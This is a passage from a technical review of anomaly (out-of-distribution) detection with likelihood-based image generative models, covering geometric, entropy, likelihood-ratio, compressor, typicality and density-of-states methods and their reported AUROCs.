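*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) uses dimension to explain how a region can have high density but almost no probability. An image has thousands of values, but the images in a dataset can usually vary locally in far fewer directions. The number of these directions is the local intrinsic dimension. A circle drawn on a sheet of paper has a local intrinsic dimension of 1, because a point on it can move only forwards or backwards. A trained model concentrates its density in a thin layer around such a lower-dimensional surface.

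Their example is a mixture of two Gaussians in three dimensions, placed far apart. The one for normal data is a flat disc, with standard deviation σ in two directions and a tiny thickness h in the third. The one for anomalies is a needle, with standard deviation σ in one direction and h in the other two. If the needle has a small share δ of the probability, then

density at the needle's centre / density at the disc's centre ≈ δσ/h

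With σ = 1, h = 0.000001 and δ = 0.0001, the needle's centre is 100 times as dense as the disc's, but only one draw in 10,000 comes from the needle. Making the needle thinner raises its density without limit but doesn't change its probability.

Kamkari and colleagues then use the rule that probability is roughly density times volume. In the example, the volume around a centre is proportional to h³(σ/h)^k, where k is the local intrinsic dimension, so every dimension lost divides the volume by σ/h. This also explains why the failure occurs only when the anomalies are simpler than the normal data. If they had more dimensions, a high density around them would mean a large probability, and the model would generate them.

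This account must also explain why a narrow peak in the density would be where the anomalies are. A model trained on photographs would be very unlikely to place one exactly at the house numbers by chance. To explain the location, Kamkari and colleagues rely on evidence that convolutional flows learn local pixel patterns common to all images, and they assume that other models behave similarly.

Their detector flags an image if its likelihood is low, or if its likelihood is high but its estimated local intrinsic dimension is low. In a flow, they estimate the dimension by taking the matrix of derivatives of the image with respect to the latent vector and counting its singular values above a cutoff. These values measure how far the image moves for a small step in each latent direction. In a diffusion model, they add a little noise to the image many times and collect the directions in which the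 network would move each noisy copy to make it more probable. These directions point straight back at the surface, so the number of independent ones is the number of dimensions perpendicular to it. Subtracting that from the total number of dimensions gives the dimension of the surface. They set the cutoffs using training images only.

The table shows AUROCs for some of their tests.

| Trained on | Anomalies | Flow, likelihood | Flow, two thresholds | Diffusion, likelihood | Diffusion, two thresholds |
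|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.063 | 0.936 | 0.064 | 0.944 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.391 | 0.655 | 0.360 | 0.648 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.073 | 0.951 | 0.240 | 0.912 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.987 | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.996 | 0.996 |

The improvement on SVHN and MNIST is very large and requires no second model or examples of anomalies. Under the flow trained on FashionMNIST, digits had higher likelihoods than clothing but lower estimated dimensions, as the explanation predicts. The two measures separated the datasets cleanly only when used together.

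These AUROCs are probably somewhat optimistic. The detector has two thresholds, and many pairs of thresholds give the same false-alarm rate. At each rate, Kamkari and colleagues score the detector using the pair that detects the most anomalies, but a user would have to choose the pair without seeing any anomalies. This scoring also ensures that the detector never does worse than the likelihood alone, because the dimension threshold can always be set so low that it flags nothing. The last two rows of the table therefore don't show that the dimension estimate is harmless when the normal data is simple.

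The results also don't single out geometry as the cause, since simple images can have small compressed files as well as low estimated dimensions. In the Gaussian example, the geometric and entropy accounts nearly coincide, because the disc's entropy exceeds the needle's by ln(σ/h), which is 13.8 nats for the values above. Kamkari and colleagues agree that the entropy argument is somewhat in line with theirs. They also report that, on image datasets, the diffusion estimator gives very different dimensions from established estimators. They suspect the detector works anyway because it depends only on how the estimates rank.

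### Better fit without better detection

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) found that detection often does not improve as models fit the normal data better. One might expect it to improve if estimation error were the whole problem. Most of their work concerns classifiers, but they also tested three kinds of generative model.

The clearest result comes from a mixture of Gaussians, one per class, fitted to features from ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. Li and colleagues started with a covariance estimated from the data and replaced it in steps with the identity matrix, which ignores how the features vary together. With each step, the mixture fit ImageNet worse but got better at detecting images from classes outside the training set.

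They also trained RealNVPs of various sizes on CelebA and tested them on CIFAR-10. The worst-fitting models detected CIFAR-10 poorly, but beyond a certain point the AUROC fell as the models assigned higher likelihood to the faces. They then scored images with the training loss of a Diffusion Transformer, a large modern image generator trained on ImageNet. This score detected plants and animals from iNaturalist fairly well but failed badly on photographs of textures.

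A one-dimensional example shows that a model with a worse fit to the normal data can be better at detecting anomalies. Let normal data follow a Gaussian centred at 0 and anomalies one centred at 2, both with standard deviation 1. Li and colleagues model the normal data with a Gaussian of the same width centred at μ. The best fit, μ = 0, treats values as more anomalous the further they are from 0 in either direction, and has an AUROC of 0.855. But the anomalies are shifted only to the right, so it is better to treat every larger value as more anomalous, as a model centred far to the left does. With μ = −5, the AUROC is 0.921, the highest any score can reach here, although the model's divergence from the normal data is 12.5 nats.

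Li and colleagues conclude that the density of the normal data doesn't measure whether an input is more likely to come from another distribution. Their example is a model that learns how common each breed of pet is. Suppose half the photographs show dogs of 1,000 breeds and half show cats of 10 breeds, with all breeds of each animal equally common. Each dog breed then has a probability of 0.0005 and each cat breed 0.05, so every dog looks 100 times as anomalous as every cat. Dividing the data by breed is too fine for someone who wants to detect anything that isn't a pet. Le Lan and Dinh warn about this choice of how to divide outcomes in discrete data.

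### Which claims conflict

Li and colleagues criticise density as a score and Zhang and colleagues defend it, but their findings are compatible. The Gaussians centred at 0 and 2 overlap, and Zhang and colleagues had already shown that a wrong model can detect anomalies better than the exact one when distributions overlap. When the supports are separate, they claim perfect detection only for an exact model. Misplacing a probability of 2⁻¹⁰²⁰ hardly changes the average likelihood on test data, so a network can gain a tenth of a bit per dimension on photographs while its error on house numbers stays the same or grows.

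Kamkari and colleagues reject poor fit as the explanation because the models they trained also gave their own samples lower likelihoods than anomalies. For instance, a flow trained on FashionMNIST gave MNIST digits higher likelihoods than the clothing images it generated. A model's density is by definition exact for its own samples, so this shows that an exact density can rank real anomalies above normal data. But the mixture in the SVHN calculation would also give house numbers a higher density than its own samples, which look like photographs. Kamkari and colleagues also accept that the model departs from the true distribution on a set of very small volume. The disagreement is largely over whether such a small departure counts as poor fit.

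The entropy decomposition also still holds. When applied to a trained network, it requires only that the network's own density be positive at the anomalies, which is true of these models regardless of the true distribution of CIFAR-10.

Researchers disagree about whether the true density of CIFAR-10 is zero at an image of a house number. Zhang and colleagues take it to be zero, and Kamkari and colleagues also assume that the two datasets do not overlap. Le Lan and Dinh doubt this. If the density is zero, an exact model would detect every house number in any coordinates, but if it is positive, even an exact model could fail. No finite sample can settle the question. No overlap seems the more natural assumption for horses and house numbers, but it seems less natural for a damaged part or an unusual heartbeat, which the normal process may occasionally produce.

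Both sides agree that detection is impossible without some assumption about the anomalies. Zhang and colleagues prove that any score computed from the density of the normal data detects some anomalies no better than chance. For example, we can draw points from a two-dimensional standard Gaussian and move each one onto a diagonal line through the centre without changing its distance from the centre. The moved points have the same densities as the originals, so even the exact density has an AUROC of 0.5. The detector of Kamkari and colleagues would also miss them, because it measures the model's dimension around a point, and this model is two-dimensional everywhere. One way to supply the missing assumption is to fit a second density to data that stands in for the anomalies.

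## Comparing the likelihood with a second model

A likelihood ratio is an anomaly score that compares how well two models predict the same input. One model, with density p, fits the normal data. The other, called the reference, has density r and usually fits more general data. The score is log p(x) − log r(x), and a low value indicates an anomaly. A model of CIFAR-10 assigns a high likelihood to an image of a house number, but so does a general model of photographs, so subtracting log r(x) removes most of the increase in score that comes from the image being easy to encode.

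### Why the entropy cancels

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem use their entropy decomposition to explain why such ratios work. The entropy H(Q) of the anomalies lowers their average log-likelihood by the same amount under both models, so subtraction removes it and leaves only the divergences:

average of (log p − log r) over Q = KL(Q ‖ r) − KL(Q ‖ p)

This is the average code length that the model of the normal data saves compared with the reference. For the normal data the saving is KL(P ‖ r) − KL(P ‖ p). Anomalies score lower on average, as they should, whenever

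KL(Q ‖ r) − KL(P ‖ r) < KL(Q ‖ p) − KL(P ‖ p)

In other words, the reference's fit must worsen less than the trained model's fit between normal data and anomalies. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem give a simpler version, in which the trained model should fit the normal data well and the reference should fit the anomalies about as well as it fits the normal data, or better.

A poor reference model can still make anomalies score higher than normal data, even when the entropy cancels. In the earlier example, the normal data and anomalies are Gaussians with standard deviations 1 and ½, and the model is exact. With a reference Gaussian of standard deviation 0.75, the average score per dimension is 0.10 nats for normal data and −0.19 for anomalies, which is the right order. With a reference of standard deviation 2, the scores are 0.32 and 0.60, so the anomalies score higher. This wide reference covers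 both kinds of data, but it fits the narrow anomalies much worse than the normal data (a divergence of 0.92 nats against 0.32). If we widen it further, its density becomes nearly constant, and the ratio ranks data almost as the plain likelihood does.

### A background model trained on corrupted data

Ren and colleagues make the reference out of the normal data itself. They assume that an input has a background part x_B and a semantic part x_S, such as the object in a photograph, and that the two are independent, so that p(x) = p(x_B) p(x_S). If both models predict the background equally well, it drops out of the ratio:

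log p(x) − log r(x) ≈ log p(x_S) − log r(x_S)

Ren and colleagues train a second network of the same architecture on corrupted copies of the training data, hoping it learns the background but not the objects. This doesn't require anyone to label which pixels belong to which. They corrupt each value with probability μ by swapping it for a different one chosen at random, a procedure inspired by genetic mutation. They can also penalise large weights, which makes the network memorise less.

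The assumption about the background holds only roughly. With μ = 0.1, one pixel in ten of a black background is no longer black. A reference that had learned the corrupted data perfectly would need at least 0.15 bits to encode each black pixel, while a model of the clean data needs almost none. μ has to be tuned so that the corruption disrupts the objects without spoiling the background. Values between 0.1 and 0.2 worked in most of the experiments. Ren and colleagues chose the settings on a separate set of anomalies, using NotMNIST (letters in many typefaces) before testing on MNIST, and greyscale versions of CIFAR-10 before testing on SVHN.

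For a PixelCNN++ trained on FashionMNIST, the ratio raised the AUROC on MNIST from 0.089 to 0.994. For one trained on CIFAR-10, it raised the AUROC on SVHN from 0.095 to 0.931, with a standard error of 0.032 over ten training runs, compared with 0.003 for the plain likelihood. Maps of the score at each pixel in the FashionMNIST experiment fit the explanation, since the likelihood came mostly from the black background and the ratio mostly from the clothes and digits.

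Ren and colleagues developed the method for DNA, where a classifier of bacteria will be given sequences from many species that biologists have not yet catalogued. They trained a recurrent network on 250-letter fragments from ten classes of bacteria discovered before 2011 and tested it on sixty classes discovered after 2016. The likelihood depended heavily on the share of the letters G and C, which ranges from 16.5% to 75% across bacteria and is a poor guide to whether a class is new. The ratio removed most of this dependence and raised the AUROC from 0.626 to 0.755. An ensemble of twenty classifiers reached only 0.695, but the ratio would still miss many new bacteria.

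### A file compressor as the reference

A reference doesn't have to be a neural network. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, the paper by Serrà and colleagues, uses an ordinary image compressor. With L(x) for the compressed size of the image in bits per dimension and log₂ p(x) also divided by the number of values, the score is

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

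A higher S means a more anomalous image. Since a code length of n bits corresponds to a probability of 2⁻ⁿ, S is a log-likelihood ratio with its sign reversed. S is positive when the compressor encodes the image in fewer bits than the network does. Serrà and colleagues suggest either flagging every image with a positive S or setting a threshold from the scores of normal images.

We can calculate this for a simple image and a complex one using the code lengths that Nalisnick and colleagues measured for their Glow model trained on CIFAR-10. The compressed sizes below are illustrative, except the one for random values, which do need about 8 bits each.

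| Image | Code length under Glow | Compressed size, L | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform grey | 0.589 | 0.1 | 0.49 |
| Average CIFAR-10 photograph | 3.464 | 4.2 | −0.74 |
| Random values | 15.773 | 8.0 | 7.77 |

A compressor needs even fewer bits than Glow for the grey image, so the image's S is positive. For the photograph, Glow needs 0.74 fewer bits per dimension than the compressor, or about 2,300 fewer in total, because it has learned what such photographs look like. Static is still easy to detect.

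House numbers are a harder case. Glow encodes them in 1.075 fewer bits per dimension than photographs, so their average S is higher only if this gap is even larger for the compressor. That is true of only some compressors, so the results for Glow depend on which one is used.

| Compressor | Trained on CIFAR-10, tested on SVHN | Trained on FashionMNIST, tested on MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| None (likelihood alone) | 0.083 | – |
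| PNG | 0.787 | 0.841 |
| JPEG2000 | 0.974 | 0.493 |
| FLIF | 0.950 | 0.997 |

Serrà and colleagues report the FLIF figures as their main result. FLIF is the most modern of the three formats and usually produced the smallest files. JPEG2000 did slightly better on house numbers but no better than chance on digits. With FLIF, the score detected blank images and MNIST digits perfectly under the CIFAR-10 model and raised the AUROC on traffic signs from 0.609 to 0.931.

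### What the re-evaluation found

Schirrmeister and colleagues pointed out a flaw in these figures. The AUROCs compare anomalies with the network's training images, not with held-out normal images. The original paper's description of the experiments states this, and its authors confirmed it in correspondence. A network usually fits its training images a little better than new ones, so any new image, normal or not, looks slightly anomalous by comparison.

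Serrà and colleagues also scored CIFAR-10 test images as if they were anomalies, which gives a way to measure this effect. A fair detector would have an AUROC of 0.5 on these images. Glow with FLIF had 0.618, so its AUROC of 0.736 on CIFAR-100 is much less impressive than it looks. PixelCNN++ with FLIF had only 0.514 on the CIFAR-10 test images and 0.535 on CIFAR-100.

Schirrmeister and colleagues could not rerun the original models because the training code was not available. They reimplemented the score with PNG and their own Glow, tested it on held-out images, and got 0.754 on SVHN. A publicly available Glow gave similar results. Most of the fall from 0.950 to 0.754 comes from switching from FLIF to PNG, since the original figure for PNG was 0.787. That leaves only 0.033 to be explained by the training images and by differences between the networks. Schirrmeister and colleagues did not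 test FLIF, so how well it does on held-out images is unknown.

The original paper also labels its results inconsistently. Two of its tables list the 0.950 under PNG, while the main results and the comparison of compressors list it under FLIF. In one of those two tables, the AUROC on SVHN rises from 0.783 to 0.950 when the number of layers doubles, but this increase probably comes from a change of compressor. Every figure in the table's last column matches the FLIF results, and the larger network's PNG result is 0.787, hardly better than the smaller network's 0.783.

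A more serious problem appears when the normal data is the simpler dataset. The plain likelihood works well in that case, and neither Ren and colleagues nor Serrà and colleagues had checked whether their correction makes detection worse. The table gives the AUROCs that Schirrmeister and colleagues measured with Glow as the model of the normal data. Each of the last three columns subtracts the log-likelihood of a different reference.

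| Normal data | Anomalies | Likelihood alone | PNG | Glow trained on Tiny Images | PixelCNN++ trained on Tiny Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.088 | 0.754 | 0.939 | 0.166 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.517 | 0.573 | 0.668 | 0.534 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 0.693 | 0.836 | 0.892 | 0.168 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.983 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-100 | 0.979 | 0.795 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

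When SVHN is the normal data, subtracting the PNG size lowers the AUROC for CIFAR-10 photographs from 0.983 to 0.744. This is probably because PNG is a crude model of images and wastes more bits on a textured photograph than on a smooth house number. Subtracting those wasted bits makes photographs look more normal than they should. Correcting with PNG is therefore risky when the anomalies could be either simpler or more complex than the normal data.

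### A twin model trained on general images

The fifth column of the table shows the method that Schirrmeister and colleagues propose. They copy their Glow model trained on Tiny Images and continue training the copy on the normal data. The score is the log-likelihood under the copy minus the log-likelihood under the original. Both networks have the same architecture and have learned the same patterns of neighbouring pixels, so the effects of these patterns on the score largely cancel. The original can be reused for other sets of normal images, whereas the background model of Ren and colleagues must be retrained for each.

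The difference between the two models' log-likelihoods is small. The general Glow encodes CIFAR-10 test images at 3.41 bits per dimension and the copy at 3.36, a difference of about 150 bits out of more than 10,000 per image. A mismatch between the two networks can easily have a larger effect, as the last column of the table shows. PixelCNN++ encodes photographs in far fewer bits than Glow does, but its advantage on house numbers is smaller. Subtracting its log-likelihood from Glow's therefore lowers the scores of CIFAR-10 images more than those of house numbers, so house numbers again tend to score higher, with an AUROC of 0.166. With PixelCNN++ for both models, the AUROC is 0.944.

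The gain on CIFAR-100 is much smaller, from 0.517 to 0.668. The general model removes the effect of what all photographs have in common, but it can't make the CIFAR-10 model more sensitive to the difference between a truck and a tractor.

On the brain scans mentioned earlier, which cover four types of MRI, subtracting the log-likelihood of the Tiny Images model raised the AUROC from 0.533 to 0.683, although that model was not trained on any scans. A reference model trained on all four types raised it to 0.783, but its training data included scans of the anomalous types, which a hospital looking for unknown problems would not have.

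### Ratios within a variational autoencoder

These corrections do not carry over well to VAEs. Xiao, Yan and Amit (2020), in *Likelihood Regret*, tested them on a VAE trained on CIFAR-10. The ratio with a background model had an AUROC of only 0.265 on SVHN. The PNG-corrected score reached 0.912 on SVHN but 0.032 on static, which the plain likelihood detects perfectly.

The subtraction fails on static because a VAE's likelihoods differ less from one dataset to another. In these experiments, the average negative log-likelihood per value was 1.86 nats (2.7 bits) higher for static than for CIFAR-10 photographs under the VAE, compared with 5.33 nats higher under Glow. In the worked example above, the compressed sizes of static and photographs differ by about 3.8 bits per value. Subtracting a difference of that size from the VAE's 2.7 bits makes static look more normal than photographs. Xiao and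 colleagues attribute the failure of the background ratio to the VAE's short code, which smooths over the individual pixels that the ratio depends on comparing.

Their own score, likelihood regret, needs only the trained VAE. Training sets the encoder's weights so that its distribution q over codes works well on average. For each new image, Xiao and colleagues keep the decoder fixed and run an optimiser to find the distribution q̂ that gives this one image the highest lower bound. With B for the lower bound, the score is the improvement:

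regret(x) = B(x, q̂) − B(x, q)

The encoder has learned to handle images like the training data, so there is little room for improvement on those images and more on anomalies. Using this improvement as the score raised the AUROC on SVHN from 0.161 to 0.876 for a VAE trained on CIFAR-10. The AUROC was 0.994 on static and 0.974 on blank images, but lower on LSUN (0.691) and CelebA (0.714). Scoring an image took less than 0.3 seconds.

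Likelihood regret measures the encoder's error on an image rather than the image's likelihood. The bound B(x, q) equals log p(x) minus the KL divergence from q to the true distribution of codes given x, and log p(x) cancels because it is the same before and after the optimisation. This avoids the problem with entropy, but it also means that detection relies on the encoder being bad at unfamiliar images. With a perfect encoder, the regret would be zero for every image. If the optimiser may change the decoder as well, it can fit almost any image, and the AUROC on SVHN falls to 0.195.

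Havtorn, Frellsen and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical VAEs Know What They Don't Know*, use a VAE with several layers of codes. The lowest layer holds fine detail and the highest holds the more abstract content. They compute the usual lower bound, then a second one in which the model ignores what the encoder found for the lowest k layers and guesses those codes from the layers above. The score is the first bound minus the second:

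LLR(x) = B(x) − B_k(x)

Guessing removes whatever is unusual about an image. In a model of celebrity faces, sunglasses turned into ordinary glasses and then disappeared as more layers relied on guesses. An anomaly should lose more, because the model fills in details typical of the training data. As with likelihood regret, log p(x) cancels.

The published averages for BIVA, a ten-layer model trained on CIFAR-10, show how the choice of k affects the score. The figures are in bits per dimension, and the score should be higher for SVHN.

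| Layers guessed, k | Average score, CIFAR-10 | Average score, SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3 | 4.3 |
| 2 | 16.2 | 22.8 |
| 3 | 33.8 | 56.7 |

With k = 2 the AUROC is 0.891, and a simpler four-layer model reaches 0.811. But with k = 1, the average score ranks the two datasets the wrong way round. For FashionMNIST and MNIST, k = 1 worked best, with an AUROC of 0.964. Havtorn and colleagues report results for the k that gave the highest AUROC on each set of anomalies, so these figures are somewhat optimistic. For practical use they suggest computing the score for every k and flagging an image if any of the scores is unusual for normal data, but they did not use this rule to compute the reported AUROCs. They also warn that the method would probably fail on anomalies that differ only in low-level detail.

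### Training against known outliers

All the methods so far leave the training objective of the main model alone. Hendrycks and colleagues change it. Their method, outlier exposure, gives the model a large, varied set of outliers during training and penalises it for treating them like normal data. For a density model, the penalty applies whenever the log-likelihood of an outlier x′ is not below that of a normal image x by at least a margin m:

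penalty = max(0, m + log p(x′) − log p(x))

Hendrycks and colleagues took the outliers for CIFAR-10 from 80 Million Tiny Images, after removing every picture that also appears in the CIFAR datasets. The AUROC of PixelCNN++ on SVHN rose from 0.158 to 0.758, which is still below what the ratios achieve.

Schirrmeister and colleagues combine outlier exposure with their ratio. They treat the ratio as a classifier that has to recognise pictures from the general dataset, and add this term to the training loss for each such picture:

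−λ log σ( [log r(x) − log p(x)] / T )

The logistic function σ turns the difference into a probability. Dividing the difference by T = 1,000 keeps σ from saturating, since log-likelihoods of whole images can differ by hundreds of nats. The weight λ is 6,000. The table gives AUROCs with CIFAR-10 as the normal data.

| Anomalies | Score | No outlier loss | Margin penalty | Ratio-based loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
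| SVHN | Likelihood | 0.088 | 0.842 | 0.955 |
| SVHN | Ratio | 0.939 | 0.965 | 0.986 |
| CIFAR-100 | Likelihood | 0.517 | 0.723 | 0.849 |
| CIFAR-100 | Ratio | 0.668 | 0.711 | 0.845 |

After a model is trained with the ratio-based loss, its likelihood alone detects anomalies nearly as well as the ratio, so a user would no longer need the second model to score new images. This loss also brings the largest gain on CIFAR-100 of any method in this group. The margin penalty was less stable, and detection with it got substantially worse late in training.

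### The knowledge that a reference brings in

Havtorn and colleagues object that most of these methods rely on knowledge of the anomalies, which may make them worse at detecting anomalies that nobody foresaw. Ren and colleagues designed their corruption to remove a known confounder and tuned it on other anomalies, the letters of NotMNIST, which are quite similar to the digits of the final test. Serrà and colleagues tune nothing, but their results show that a compressor suited to detecting house numbers can be useless for detecting digits, so choosing between compressors requires some idea of what the anomalies will look like.

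Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem agree that compressors and general image collections bring in outside knowledge, but note that others consider some such knowledge essential. The proof by Zhang and colleagues also rules out an assumption-free alternative. Havtorn and colleagues describe their method as free of assumptions about anomalies, but it assumes that anomalies differ in high-level content, and they selected k with access to the anomalies. The objection is better directed at particular assumptions than at the use of assumptions in general.

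The gain on CIFAR-100 is weak evidence that outlier exposure helps detect outliers unlike those used in training, because the CIFAR-100 images belong to the same collection as the training outliers. SVHN is a better test, since a random sample of web pictures would seldom show street numbers. Hendrycks and colleagues also found that a classifier of house numbers, trained with natural photographs as the outliers, could detect emojis and letters. The variety of the outliers seems to matter a great deal. When the team used images distorted with noise as the outliers, the classifier memorised the noise and got no better at detecting anything else. The flows that Kirichenko and colleagues trained to reject only celebrity faces still accepted house numbers. Large, varied collections are easy to find for photographs and text, but they may not exist for machine vibrations or payment records.

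## Testing for typical values instead of high ones

Outlier exposure needs a large collection of outliers, and most likelihood ratios need a second model. In 2019, Nalisnick and colleagues proposed a typicality test that needs only the trained model and some normal data. Normal inputs rarely have the highest possible likelihood. Their log-likelihoods cluster around an average, so the test flags values too far from it in either direction, including the overly high likelihood of an image of a house number.

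### The typicality test

The test examines a batch of M inputs at a time and assumes that they are either all normal or all anomalous.

1. Compute the average negative log-likelihood of the training data. This serves as an estimate of the entropy, H.
2. Draw 50 batches of M images, with replacement, from held-out normal data. For each batch, measure how far its average negative log-likelihood is from H.
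3. Set the threshold at the 99th percentile of these 50 distances.
4. For a new batch, compute |−(1/M) Σ log p(x_m) − H| and flag the batch if the result exceeds the threshold.

Steps 2 and 3 are a bootstrap, which estimates how much a statistic varies by resampling the data. They use held-out images because a model usually fits its training images a little too well.

One could also estimate H from images that the model generates, but this worked worse than using training images. With a Glow trained on FashionMNIST, the test flagged every batch of 25 NotMNIST letters when H was estimated from training images, but none when it was estimated from generated ones. Nalisnick and colleagues attribute the difference to the generated images' likelihoods being more spread out.

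The table gives the share of batches that the test flagged.

| Glow trained on | Batches from | M = 2 | M = 10 | M = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 (false alarms) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.42 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 0.64 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ImageNet | SVHN | 0.78 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
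| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.14 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The test works whether the anomalies are simpler or more complex than the normal data. The bootstrap seems to matter little, since an ordinary t-test on the log-likelihoods did about as well (0.44 on SVHN with pairs of images).

Larger batches help because averaging the log-likelihood over M images divides its spread by √M and leaves the gap between the datasets unchanged. If the log-likelihoods of both datasets follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.08 on SVHN corresponds to a gap of about 2.0 standard deviations for single images and about 6.3 for batches of ten.

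Morningstar, Ham and colleagues (2020), in *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, prove a bound that separates the two sources of false alarms. With P for the normal data, the chance that a normal batch misses the true entropy by more than ε is at most

[KL(P ‖ p)² + Var(log p) / M] / ε²

Maximum likelihood training lowers the divergence but does nothing directly about the variance, which is largest, relative to the batch, when M = 1.

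### Single images

Most applications don't provide batches of ten images that are all normal or all anomalous, so Morningstar and colleagues scored images one at a time by their distance from H. For a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, this score had an AUROC of 0.870 on SVHN, compared with 0.064 for the plain likelihood.

We can estimate how much a two-sided score loses. Suppose the log-likelihoods of normal data and anomalies follow bell curves of equal width, and a one-sided score in the right direction correctly ranks a share A of pairs of one normal example and one anomaly. The two-sided score then correctly ranks A² + (1 − A)² of them. For SVHN, the right direction is to treat high likelihoods as anomalous, so A is 0.936 and the formula gives 0.88, close to the measured 0.870.

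Testing for typicality also lowers the AUROC when plain likelihood already works. The same Glow model detected CelebA faces with an AUROC of 0.914 by likelihood and 0.848 by typicality, close to the 0.843 that the formula predicts.

Other networks gave different results. Kim and Yoon measured 0.887 on SVHN with ResFlow, a flow built from residual networks, but only 0.493 with their own Glow. The formula predicts 0.85 for that Glow, so its likelihoods don't follow two bell curves of equal width.

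### Anomalies with an ordinary likelihood

The test fails altogether when anomalies have the same average likelihood as normal data. In the earlier example of a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions with an exact model, anomalies could have a variance of 0.25 in half of the values and 1.75 in the other half, like a picture whose left side is faded and whose right side has too much contrast. The average of x² over all values is still 1, so the average log-likelihood is −1.419 nats per dimension, the same as for normal data.

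The anomalies' log-likelihoods vary slightly more than those of normal data, with a standard deviation of 49 nats instead of 39. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the test would flag about 4% of anomalous batches. Larger batches would not help, because both standard deviations shrink at the same rate. Yet the left half alone has a log-likelihood 576 nats higher in anomalies than in normal data, where its standard deviation is 28 nats.

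Nalisnick and colleagues found two real cases in which the test fails. Under a Glow trained on CelebA, the log-likelihoods of faces and of CIFAR images peak at nearly the same value. The CIFAR average was even closer to the training average than the average for unseen faces was, so no threshold could separate the two. A PixelCNN trained on FashionMNIST had the same problem with NotMNIST, a dataset of letters, and the test flagged 1% of the NotMNIST batches at every batch size.

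These coincidences depend on the model as well as the data. With Glow or a VAE trained on FashionMNIST, the typicality test flagged every batch of 25 from NotMNIST. With the PixelCNN, a test that compared the gradients of the log-likelihood with respect to the pixels, instead of the likelihood itself, flagged every NotMNIST batch of ten.

### Disagreement between models

Choi and Jang looked for the missing information in the differences between several models trained on the same data. Their ensemble score, mentioned earlier, is the Watanabe–Akaike information criterion (WAIC):

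WAIC(x) = (mean of log p(x) over the models) − (variance of log p(x) over the models)

A low score indicates an anomaly. With five Glow models trained on CIFAR-10, the score reached an AUROC of 1.000 on SVHN and raised the AUROC on CelebA from 0.756 to 0.997. It stayed at chance for upside-down photographs.

Choi and Jang were surprised by this and argued that WAIC "shouldn't work". When they fitted an ensemble of Gaussians to samples from a Gaussian, WAIC was highest at the centre, which lies outside the typical set, and fell steadily with distance, as the likelihood does. They suggested that the likelihood of the house numbers in SVHN might be unusually sensitive to how training starts. When they mapped images into the latent space, the distance from its centre did vary more between models for SVHN than for CIFAR-10.

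Other groups could not reproduce the result on SVHN. Nalisnick and colleagues also trained five Glow models, and the SVHN scores overlapped with the CIFAR-10 scores or were higher. Neither the original experiment's optimiser nor its early stopping made a difference. Morningstar and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.143 in their table and 0.06 in their text. These results, together with the 0.221 that Ren and colleagues obtained on MNIST, suggest that the original figure was specific to one set of trained models.

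The choice of units could also have contributed, though this is a guess. WAIC subtracts a variance from a mean, so rescaling the log-likelihood changes the balance between them. SVHN's advantage of 3,300 bits is about 2,290 nats per image. To cancel it, the variance across models must be 2,290 higher for SVHN, which requires a standard deviation of at least 48 nats. Dividing every log-likelihood by 3,072 first would reduce the advantage to 0.745, but it would reduce the variance from that same standard deviation to 0.00024.

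### Several statistics at once

In the half-faded picture, the total likelihood looked normal but its two parts did not. Density-of-states estimation, the method of Morningstar and colleagues, therefore checks several statistics of the model together. The name comes from physics, where the density of states describes how many states of a system have a given energy. Here it describes how common a value of a statistic is among normal inputs.

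For Glow, one method computes the log-likelihood and its two terms, the latent term and the volume term, for every training image, then fits a second density to these three values. It treats a new image as anomalous if its values are rare under this second density, whether they are high or low.

They tried two ways to fit it. The first fits a smoothed histogram to each statistic and adds up the three log-densities. This treats the statistics as independent, even though the log-likelihood is the sum of the other two. The second uses a one-class support vector machine (SVM), which learns a boundary around the joint values. The table gives AUROCs on single images with Glow.

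| Trained on | Anomalies | Likelihood | WAIC | Typicality | Separate histograms | One-class SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.064 | 0.143 | 0.870 | 0.973 | 0.955 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.914 | 0.928 | 0.848 | 0.976 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.520 | 0.532 | 0.548 | 0.569 | 0.571 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.990 | 0.802 | 0.970 | 0.988 | 0.962 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.404 | 0.507 | 0.634 | 0.861 | 0.949 |

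The last row shows the case where the likelihoods coincide. Nalisnick and colleagues had seen this as a fundamental limitation of using likelihoods. Morningstar and colleagues plotted the two terms against each other and found that their sums are similar for CIFAR-10 images and faces, but the two datasets separate clearly on the plot. CIFAR-100 remains hard for every score in the table.

Zhang and colleagues proved that any score computed from the density alone misses some anomalies. Their proof does not directly cover this method, because two flows with the same density can divide it differently between the latent and volume terms. But detection then depends on how a particular network divides the density, which training does not control.

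Performance also depends on the choice of statistics. Osada and colleagues proposed a similar detector that fits a mixture of Gaussians to the latent term and the PNG file size. When Kim and Yoon tested it with a ResFlow trained on CIFAR-10, its AUROC was 0.892 on SVHN but 0.405 on CelebA.

### Likelihoods inside a probabilistic circuit

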